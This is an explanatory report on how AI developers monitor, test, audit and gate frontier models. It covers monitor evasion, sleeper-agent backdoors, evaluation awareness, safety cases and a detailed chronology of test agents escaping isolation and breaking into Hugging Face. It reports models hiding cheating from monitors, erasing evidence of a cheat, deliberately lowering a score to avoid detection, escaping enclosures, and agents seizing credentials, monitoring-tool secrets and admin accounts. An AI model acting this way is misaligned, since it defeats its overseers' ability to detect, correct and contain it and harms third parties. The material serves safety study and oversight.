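The institute also tested how well a monitor works when it sees only a model's actions. In the most weakly defended of several simulated enclosures, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees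 no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

The decline could have several causes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that badly specified rewards can make reasoning less monitorable, and lists other possible causes from earlier research. Developers may train the model against a monitor or accidentally include its chain of thought in the grading. The model may do more of its reasoning in internal states, as Agent-3 does in AI 2027. Habits it learns for its graded answers may also spread to its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

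A careful team can avoid some of these causes, but perhaps not all. Better pretraining may also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If so, the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 would have made its models harder to read, whatever the reinforcement learning team did afterwards. OpenAI has had a problem of this kind. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed, mentions work to find the root cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models.

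### Training against the symptom

Penalising a model when a monitor catches it planning to cheat can backfire by teaching it to hide its plans. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 60% of the time, cheating always earns the full score of 1, and the team subtracts 1 whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning. Cheating then scores 0 if the monitor finds the plan, but it still scores 1 if the plan goes undetected, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average.

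| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

Penalising a model when its reasoning reveals cheating makes open cheating score worse than honesty, but cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal now scores best. Since reinforcement learning moves the model towards higher-scoring behaviour, the monitor may stop flagging cheating while the cheating continues. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025, when models penalised for bad thoughts learned to hide them.

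Penalties fail in this way when training punishes the evidence of a fault but still rewards the fault itself. If the grader caught the cheating itself, both kinds of cheating would lose their reward and honesty would score higher than either.

Researchers had seen a more artificial version of the problem in Anthropic's January 2024 "sleeper agents" study. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safer than they were.

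The researchers had planted the fault themselves, and a sceptic could fairly object to the result on that ground. A 2025 Anthropic study weakened this objection by finding misalignment that grew out of reward hacking. More encouragingly, Anthropic researchers found in April 2024 that simple probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, though a deliberately planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

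In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to scheme. Covert misbehaviour became much rarer in their tests, but evaluation awareness makes the improvement hard to interpret. The rate might have fallen because training made the models less inclined to misbehave, or because it made them more alert to tests and better behaved during them. A team can try to tell which happened by comparing runs where the model writes that it suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, but this again depends on readable reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's December work found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

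### Mend the task

The mildest response is to repair the task that rewarded the wrong behavior and continue training. If a model has been editing its tests, the team moves them to a location where the model cannot change them. This takes little effort and removes the cause. OpenAI's recent guidelines call for AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks in bulk.

Repairing the task changes only what the model learns from then on. What it has already learned stays in the weights and may affect how it behaves on other tasks. To find out, the team needs a separate set of tasks with different loopholes that it never uses for training. If the model stops cheating on the repaired task but still cheats on the separate ones, the team has removed one loophole without removing the model's tendency to cheat.

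The team might also blame its training data and screen out anything harmful, but a screen can catch only the kinds of harm its designers anticipated. Data could in principle pass the screen and still make a model misaligned, so a clean result can't show whether the data caused the fault.

### Retrain from an earlier checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes the learned behaviour, whereas fixing the training task alone does not. It is the best response when the team understands the cause, provided that the team has kept a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and fixes the task before resuming training. Otherwise the second run will probably produce the same behaviour.

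With 64 saved checkpoints, the team can find the first one that shows the behaviour in six tests, provided the behaviour persists once it has appeared. They test the middle checkpoint, discard the half in which the change did not begin, and repeat. However, this method only finds when the behaviour became visible. The disposition behind it may be older, especially if the model had been cheating too rarely for anyone to notice.

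The retrained model needs more than the test that caught the old model's fault. If the fault returns at about the same stage despite the repair, the team has misidentified the cause. Even if it does not return, the team should run the tests for unrelated misbehaviour and compare the new model's internal readings with those of the checkpoint it started from.

Experiments can help confirm the cause. OpenAI's guidelines require researchers to investigate serious misalignment with targeted ablation or resampling, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. In an ablation, researchers remove one suspected cause and see whether the fault still appears. In resampling, they let the model continue many times from the same point to learn whether a bad action was a fluke or its usual choice.

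### Change the reward

A developer cannot repair thousands of training tasks one at a time, and some faults, such as a model overstating what it has achieved, occur in all of them. Changing the reward affects every task at once. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was improving its reward models, the AI graders that score attempts, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across tasks. It said it was also training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

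This option is the most likely to hide the fault, for the reason shown in the table of rewards. One safeguard is a second monitor whose outputs are never used in training. If the first monitor stops flagging problems while the second continues to flag them, the model has learned to satisfy the first.

Even the second monitor becomes less reliable with use. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that the monitor rates least suspicious, it has selected for a model that the monitor does not flag, even though the monitor's ratings were never used as a reward. The team should use the monitor rarely, and should not keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging the model.

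Developers can also check a retrained model by replaying old failures. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI retrained it, built new tests from the incidents, and put it back into a small set of the same situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. However, a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the problem is fixed, and it covers only failures the company already knows about.

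### Stop the run

Stopping makes most sense when the team does not understand the warning signs or suspects that the model is concealing something, because further training might alter the evidence. The team can preserve the checkpoints and logs and investigate a model that is no longer changing. But stopping also leaves computers idle, delays the release and may mean losing the lead over a competitor.

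A developer can limit the losses from a pause by halting only the riskiest work. In August 2026, as part of a wider slowdown, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Small runs take less compute and are quick to repeat, but they can miss a fault that appears only in a more capable model, such as the one the large run would produce.

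Stopping a training run doesn't fix a fault, though unlike retraining, it can't hide one. The risk is that the team restarts because the agreed pause has ended, even though it understands the cause no better. The team should write down what evidence would justify a restart before the delay begins to influence its judgment.

For an ordinary, well-understood case of reward hacking, it is usually enough to repair the task and return to an earlier checkpoint. If there are signs of concealment, the company should stop the run. The worst choice is to penalise the sign and keep training, which causes almost no disruption that week but may remove the only warning the company will get.

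### Safety cases before a run continues

These choices are easier to make well if somebody has to justify continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. OpenBrain, by contrast, let Agent-3 continue because nobody could prove it was dangerous.

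AISI applies safety cases to training as well as deployment, and has explained why they get harder to make as models become more capable. A developer can defend a weak model by showing that it lacks the ability to do severe harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer must show that it won't use it or that the safeguards would hold. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper produced with researchers from several institutes, gives a first sketch of such an argument for scheming but acknowledges that crucial details are missing.

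On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

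卜 describes a procedure in which the training team writes an argument covering how it trains for alignment, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run. The alignment part includes reviews of the data by people and by software, adjustments to the graders, and a check on whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report.

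The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to activate a plan to pause every run that relied on that case. OpenAI said it was still putting these rules into practice.

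The single veto is a real improvement on the committee in AI 2027, where six votes outweighed four. The dissenting report also partly answers an objection in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, that asking people to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. But the report only works if the dissenter feels free to write it. Korbak and colleagues, one of whom had helped to lead OpenAI's safety-case programme, say that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side's account of a dispute, but such fear would damage this procedure more than most others.

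The other serious objection concerns rare faults. Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations and still common enough to occur in use. If a model turns hostile once in 10,000 tasks, then 1,000 independent tests have a 90% chance of missing it:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

A model that turns hostile in one of every 10,000 tasks would do so about 100 times in a million tasks. The team would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, assuming the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A sound safety case therefore has to rest partly on containment and monitoring, which can limit the damage from faults that tests miss.

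OpenAI wrote these guidelines for itself and can loosen them. Anthropic set a precedent in February 2026, when it rolled back its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its control over them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

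## Deciding whether a company may use a new model for its own research

Once a model is trained, the company's researchers want to use it because it is better than the one they have. Letting them do so gives the model access that no customer would get. In November 2026 OpenAI set out its rules for this step in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model in ordinary staff use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to a Japanese news report on the document (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI considers this a major change in risk.

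The model can also influence its successor. A scheming model that writes training code, filters data or grades another model's attempts could plant faults in that work, as Agent-4 planned to do in AI 2027. The model also runs inside a company with an enormous supply of computing power. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who covers AI risk, compares an AI company to a bank, because robbers go where the money is and an AI that wants computing power would go where the computers are.

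Outside scrutiny has mostly come later, around public release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, notes that third parties have mainly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces, although the risk depends on how developers use and govern models internally. The transparency laws of California, New York and the EU also focus on models on public sale. Wiblin argues that they cover a model only at that stage, but California's law places some duties on large developers over internal use. The UK's AISI shifted its emphasis in October 2026, when its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were now emerging during development.

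Companies had few public plans for this stage. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed eight companies and found no public plan for controlling a misaligned model at seven of them. The eighth, Google DeepMind, had an early sketch. Anthropic had promised to write a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, but only once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment if a model was good enough at hacking. Both commitments applied only once a model reached a certain level of ability, so a model could have kept them from applying by deliberately doing badly on ability tests.

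### Testing how the model behaves

A company normally begins with behavioural tests, which put the model in a situation and record what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of such tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour. Before a model leaves its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. It also replays recorded jobs from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model handles them. Because these jobs were once real work, they are harder for the model to recognise as tests.

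A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to test results, so evaluation awareness weakens the basis of their safety frameworks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They expect more capable models to use it in other ways, including to get round oversight once deployed internally.

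In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested causes better behaviour or only coincides with it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, and fewer when they added such remarks. The awareness was therefore causing some of the good behaviour.

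Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, and suppressed it during an automated audit to reduce the model's awareness of being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage reporting that misaligned behaviour rose moderately as a result. Suppressing random directions had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the rise wasn't just a result of interfering with the model. Even with its awareness of testing suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did normally. So Opus 4.6 had looked somewhat better behaved in the test than it was, but the difference wasn't dramatic. Suppression also works only on the forms of awareness that researchers have found.

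### What a test result is worth

Some invented numbers show how much a test can change a company's mind. Suppose that before any testing there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. A test flags 80% of schemers, and wrongly flags 10% of other models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 scheme and 900 do not. The test flags 80 of the schemers and 90 of the others, so fewer than half of the flagged models are schemers:

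P(scheming | flag) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

If the model passes, it is one of the 20 schemers and 810 others that the test did not flag, and the chance that it schemes falls to about 2.4%. If schemers recognise half of the tests and behave well in those, the test flags only 40 of the 100 schemers. The other 60 pass, and a model that passes then has about a 7% chance of being a schemer.

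| Result | Chance that the model schemes |
|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% |
| One clean test | 2.4% |
| One clean test, if schemers recognise half the tests | 7% |
| One flag | 47% |
| Two flags from independent tests | 88% |
| Two flags from related tests (example below) | 62% |

The 88% holds only if the second test makes its mistakes independently of the first. Real tests often share a weakness. For example, both might flag any model that tends to play along with a dramatic story, whether or not it would act the same way at work. If the second test flags 90% of the schemers that the first one flagged, and half of the harmless models instead of a tenth, then 72 schemers and 45 harmless models out of the original 1,000 are flagged twice. In that case, 62% of the models flagged twice are schemers. If the second test always repeated the first one's result, the figure would stay at 47%. A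 company learns more from a different kind of second test, such as an examination of the model's internals, than from another batch of similar scenarios.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who began with a 1% chance of scheming would put it at about 7% after one flag, while a colleague who began with 10% would put it at 47%. They could end up arguing about the test when they actually disagree about how often training produces schemers.

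None of these figures decides what to do, because the two possible errors have different costs. Let D be the cost of holding back a harmless model and H the harm from using a schemer. Holding the model back has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H)

where p is the chance that the model schemes. If H is 20 times D, the threshold is about 4.8%. A clean result that leaves a 2.4% chance is then good enough to go ahead, and a clean result that leaves 7% isn't. Whether schemers can recognise the tests would settle the decision, and the company would not find that out from the test scores.

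The company can also lower H by giving the model less access. If a schemer could then do only 10 times as much harm as a delay would, the threshold would rise to about 9% and both clean results would justify limited use, though a model with one flag would still fail.

### Audits and the inside of the model

An alignment audit is more open-ended than a test because the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. They investigate with whatever access they have. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a secret goal and asking other researchers to find it.

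The model's goal was to please reward models even when users would not like the result. The researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to avoid admitting its goal. The model also exploited quirks it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a set of habits.

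Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable subjects.

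The result is encouraging for a developer, which has all this access, and discouraging for an outside tester who has only an interface. But four teams are a small sample, and the fourth might have failed even with this access. The planted goal was also unusually easy to trace, because documents in the training data described the quirks the model was exploiting. A goal that arose by itself in reinforcement learning might leave nothing in the data to search for. Every team also examined a model with a hidden goal, so the exercise can't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless one.

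Internal features can still add evidence that a transcript lacks. Wiblin describes how an Anthropic model faced with a hard cryptographic puzzle tricked the program that checked its answer, and made the trick erase itself afterwards. Features related to strategic manipulation became active while the model was running the clean-up commands. An investigator who saw only the commands might have thought the model was tidying up. These features can raise false alarms, just as the probes used in training can, so they are most useful when a case already looks suspicious.

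Apollo Research has proposed a standard for the whole file of evidence. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- Training did not reward subversion of the developer.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke the model suggest no tendency towards subversion.
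- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- People would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Nobody can make the third claim about a model that staff have not used yet. The first decision to allow internal use therefore has to rest on the other three claims, and the company should revisit that decision once it has records of real work.

### What outside reviewers have found

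A company that wants the model for its own research is poorly placed to judge the evidence alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded part of this in his September essay, writing of the company's very long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, presents the first broad outside assessment of internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored the models. METR asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity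 to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop it.

The misbehavior was mostly a by-product of trying to finish tasks. On one hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another incident that Wiblin describes, the same model was told to use a particular older AI model, but the account had run out of credit. It noted that the grader checked only the output and went online to find a free substitute. Another model got hold of the answer key and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. These incidents show models ignoring limits and hiding it, but they are not evidence of a long-term plan against the company.

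METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to work out how a hostile Claude could avoid the company's monitoring. He found serious weaknesses, some of which Anthropic fixed quickly. He still expected that a misaligned model that kept taking harmful actions would be caught within days, or weeks at most, and thought the company could mostly find and undo what it had done.

The models' own limitations were the better protection. Rein described 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways to subvert the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The models also made obvious mistakes that drew attention to them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

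METR had more editorial freedom than in its earlier work with companies, but companies could still redact material, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. However, any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so the method would work less well for companies with something bad to hide, which most need this scrutiny.

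METR's second assessment concerned Anthropic alone. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had put the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but maintained that the evidence could plausibly still support the older rating. The new report, which is 186 pages long according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the situation on 15 July, when only Anthropic's own staff used its most capable model.

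In its review of 20 October, METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made it think the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

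This reassurance is fragile for a company deciding about its next model, because that model is meant to be more capable. The conclusion for July does not carry over to a model trained in December. The review also appeared three months after the date it covered, too late to affect whether staff could use the models it assessed.

Embedded assessors, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could be faster. GovAI recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, cover model alignment and the monitoring, permissions and security of internal agents, and have a clear route for escalating concerns. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would do this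 work there. These arrangements are all voluntary, and an assessor who finds a problem needs somebody at the company with the power to withhold the model.

### OpenAI's review gates

A company that is satisfied with the evidence can open access in stages. It might first let a few staff use the model on routine code, then more staff with more tools, and only at the end let the model work on training its successor. Each stage limits the damage from a mistake and produces evidence that no test could. OpenAI had given staff only limited use of its long-running model, so it could pause access before the failures its tests had missed spread more widely.

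OpenAI's November rules divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before entering the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it considers current alignment research too weak to prevent harm alone. For internal deployment, the model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also installs the classifiers it uses for the public version, which block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

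OpenAI monitors everything a frontier model produces in internal use, especially for attempts to send data out of the company. It normally requires Codex users to run a program that assesses risky actions and returns them to the user for a decision. An internal safety advisory group, overseen by a safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board, may check the decisions at each stage. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold release.

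The best feature of these gates is that somebody has to approve the model before it gets access to Slack and the source code, when the company loses little by saying no.

OpenAI assesses its own work, and the process has two other weaknesses. When a model moves into internal use, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, which it had just judged insufficient by itself. Monitoring continues, but the main new evidence that the alignment is good enough comes from tests, and evaluation awareness affects their results.

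The second weakness is that the gate controls only a model's exit from isolation. Staff can already use the model during the research stage, as long as it stays isolated. OpenAI's example of that stage is the team of 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The gate would not obviously stop a model from doing a great deal of AI research in isolation, and its ideas and code could reach the successor through the people who read them.

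### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced a delay to the company's next training run. He also said that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

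Such a wait gives auditors time to work before the research teams depend on the model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, likes the approach, partly because it lets a company practise. In his model, applying Anthropic's wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The figures for these longer waits assume that they begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous, and the uncertainty is wide.

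In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) roughly shares the philosopher's complaint that speed limits only slow a car heading for a cliff. He finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI.

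Six 14-day waits would take 84 days, but they would delay progress by less because the previous model keeps working. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. In 14 days the old model produces 28 days' worth of unaided progress, which the new one would have produced in a little over nine. Each wait then delays progress by less than five days, and six delay it by about four weeks. Häggström is right that this adds little time to solve alignment, but two weeks is considerably more valuable as time to examine one model before it starts work.

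However, the wait covers only research on capabilities, so the new model could start on ordinary engineering or alignment research on the first day, and Agent-4 sabotaged alignment research in AI 2027. The wait also ends on a set date, whatever the auditors have found. Anthropic would do better to combine it with something like OpenAI's gate, so that the company could use the model only after two weeks and a favourable review.

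### Why withdrawal gets harder

Companies come to rely on a model gradually. In the essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum from AI that writes code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. No single step on that spectrum looks like the point where a company can no longer manage without its AI.

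The first effect of withdrawing a model is slower research. In the example above, going back to the old model would cut the pace by a third. A company that still has the old model running can switch back in an afternoon. The change takes longer if the company has reassigned the old model's computers to the new one or reorganised its teams around what the new one can do.

Then somebody has to check the work the model has already done. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes to the company's code every day and a reviewer can properly recheck 20 a day. After ten days of use, 50 reviewers would need ten days to check everything. After 100 days of use, they would need 100 days. By then, later code, experiments and perhaps a new model would depend on the changes under review. The company could ask another AI to do the checking, if it has one that is capable enough and trustworthy.

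Withdrawing a suspect model may be difficult, because companies generally monitor their models with their own models. Wiblin explains that this can work even with a monitor nobody fully trusts, because staff can slip in invented examples of bad behaviour and check whether the monitor reports them. But if the suspect model is also the monitor, withdrawing it removes some of the company's protection when the company most needs it.

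These losses change the decision even when the evidence stays the same. With H at 20 times D, a 7% chance of scheming was enough to keep the model out. If reliance makes the loss from withdrawal four times as large and the possible harm has not grown, the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 17%, so a 7% chance no longer justifies withdrawing the model. In reality the harm probably grows too, since a model the company relies on has more access and more influence over its successor. If the harm also grew fourfold, the threshold would stay at 4.8%. But managers are likely to update only their figure for the loss from withdrawal, because they see that loss in every late project while the possible harm remains an estimate.

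A company can keep withdrawal practical by preparing before the new model starts work. It can keep the previous model in service, label every change the new model makes, and have people or an older model monitor it. It should also write down what evidence would lead it to withdraw the model, before its researchers come to depend on it.

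## How an alarm was handled in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face after getting onto the internet during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI staff had seen the first warning about six weeks earlier. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a detailed chronology on 26 August and let outside researchers examine what the agents had done.

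The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain them. The dates and times below (in UTC) come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

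### 26 May: one team sees something

Around May 26, while the research model was still in reinforcement learning, an internal team saw agents using the internet and an agent exchanging messages with other agents, both without OpenAI's permission.

The team could have asked for the run to stop, had the route to the internet closed, or told the security staff. Any of these would have caused little disruption, since the model was only partly trained and nobody depended on it. OpenAI has not published what the team did with its observation, but the leaders who handled the next serious alarm did not know about the messages. The company has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who must respond, which suggests that the team had no clear rule to follow in May.

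Training continued. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model and found that the more serious kinds of forbidden contact between agents had increased sharply during it. By July, the model had done much of what it would later do in the test during training.

### 27 June: the on-call staff let the run continue

A month later, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were communicating with one another and using a shared internal service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

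OpenAI has not explained this advice. A plausible reason is that security staff mostly look for intruders and stop worrying about strange traffic once they trace it to the company's own hacking test. But the responders had just learned that this test had left the enclosure it was supposed to stay in.

Stopping the run would have meant repeating some tests. Suppose that this would have taken one day of work, and that a break-in at another company would have done as much harm as losing 100 days of work. Weighing the delay against the expected harm, the staff should have stopped the run if they saw more than about a 1% chance of a break-in.

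The agents had in fact gained administrator rights over the shared service the evening before, and they kept them for another eight days.

### 5 to 7 July: a quick repair and a restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version without the known flaw was running less than six hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

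As a response to a software flaw, this was fast and competent, but the responders repaired the service and then returned the same models to it, with the same tendency to look for a way out. The leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been in contact or why that mattered. Two groups of OpenAI employees had already seen such contact, one in May and one in June.

The company could have kept the tests off until someone had read the agents' chains of thought. That would probably have revealed the problem, because the agents wrote openly there about cheating and about deceiving the program that graded them. But the monitors that read chains of thought didn't cover these tests, and with the service working again there was no obvious reason to wait.

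OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says "could have" instead of "should have".

### 8 to 13 July: the break-in

Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart. On the 10th they found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, which other people had left exposed online. At 04:38 on the 11th they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and eleven and a half hours later they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after that, they had gained administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines. By the end they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

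OpenAI made no decision during these six days because nobody there had received an alarm. The agents had been online for just over three days before they took anything from Hugging Face. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had already ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish.

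### 16 to 20 July: a second alert and the connection

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, apparently not yet suspecting that its own agents were responsible. It could have searched its records for traffic from its agents to Hugging Face, and had reason to, because agents had taken over one of OpenAI's services less than two weeks earlier.

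Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal network. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. The alert did not show which test had caused it, so responders had to find out before they began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

The agents gained more access during those five and a half hours. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 16:00 they controlled one of the machines running the test environment, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. An intruder with the monitoring tool's credentials might be able to interfere with the next alarm, though OpenAI does not report that these agents tried.

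Once the runs were stopping, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, blocked the test from starting anywhere in the company, and temporarily cut off outside network access for all work of this kind. They also preserved files that the agents had stored with another company, and found credentials for Hugging Face among them. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials because its own intruder had taken them, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the responders had deleted everything to clean up quickly, they might have missed the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion.

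### 21 to 29 July: disclosure and shutdown

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, the day after discovering it, but outsiders wanted much more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on, and that a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for the details of the hack and $100 million of computing power to build defences.

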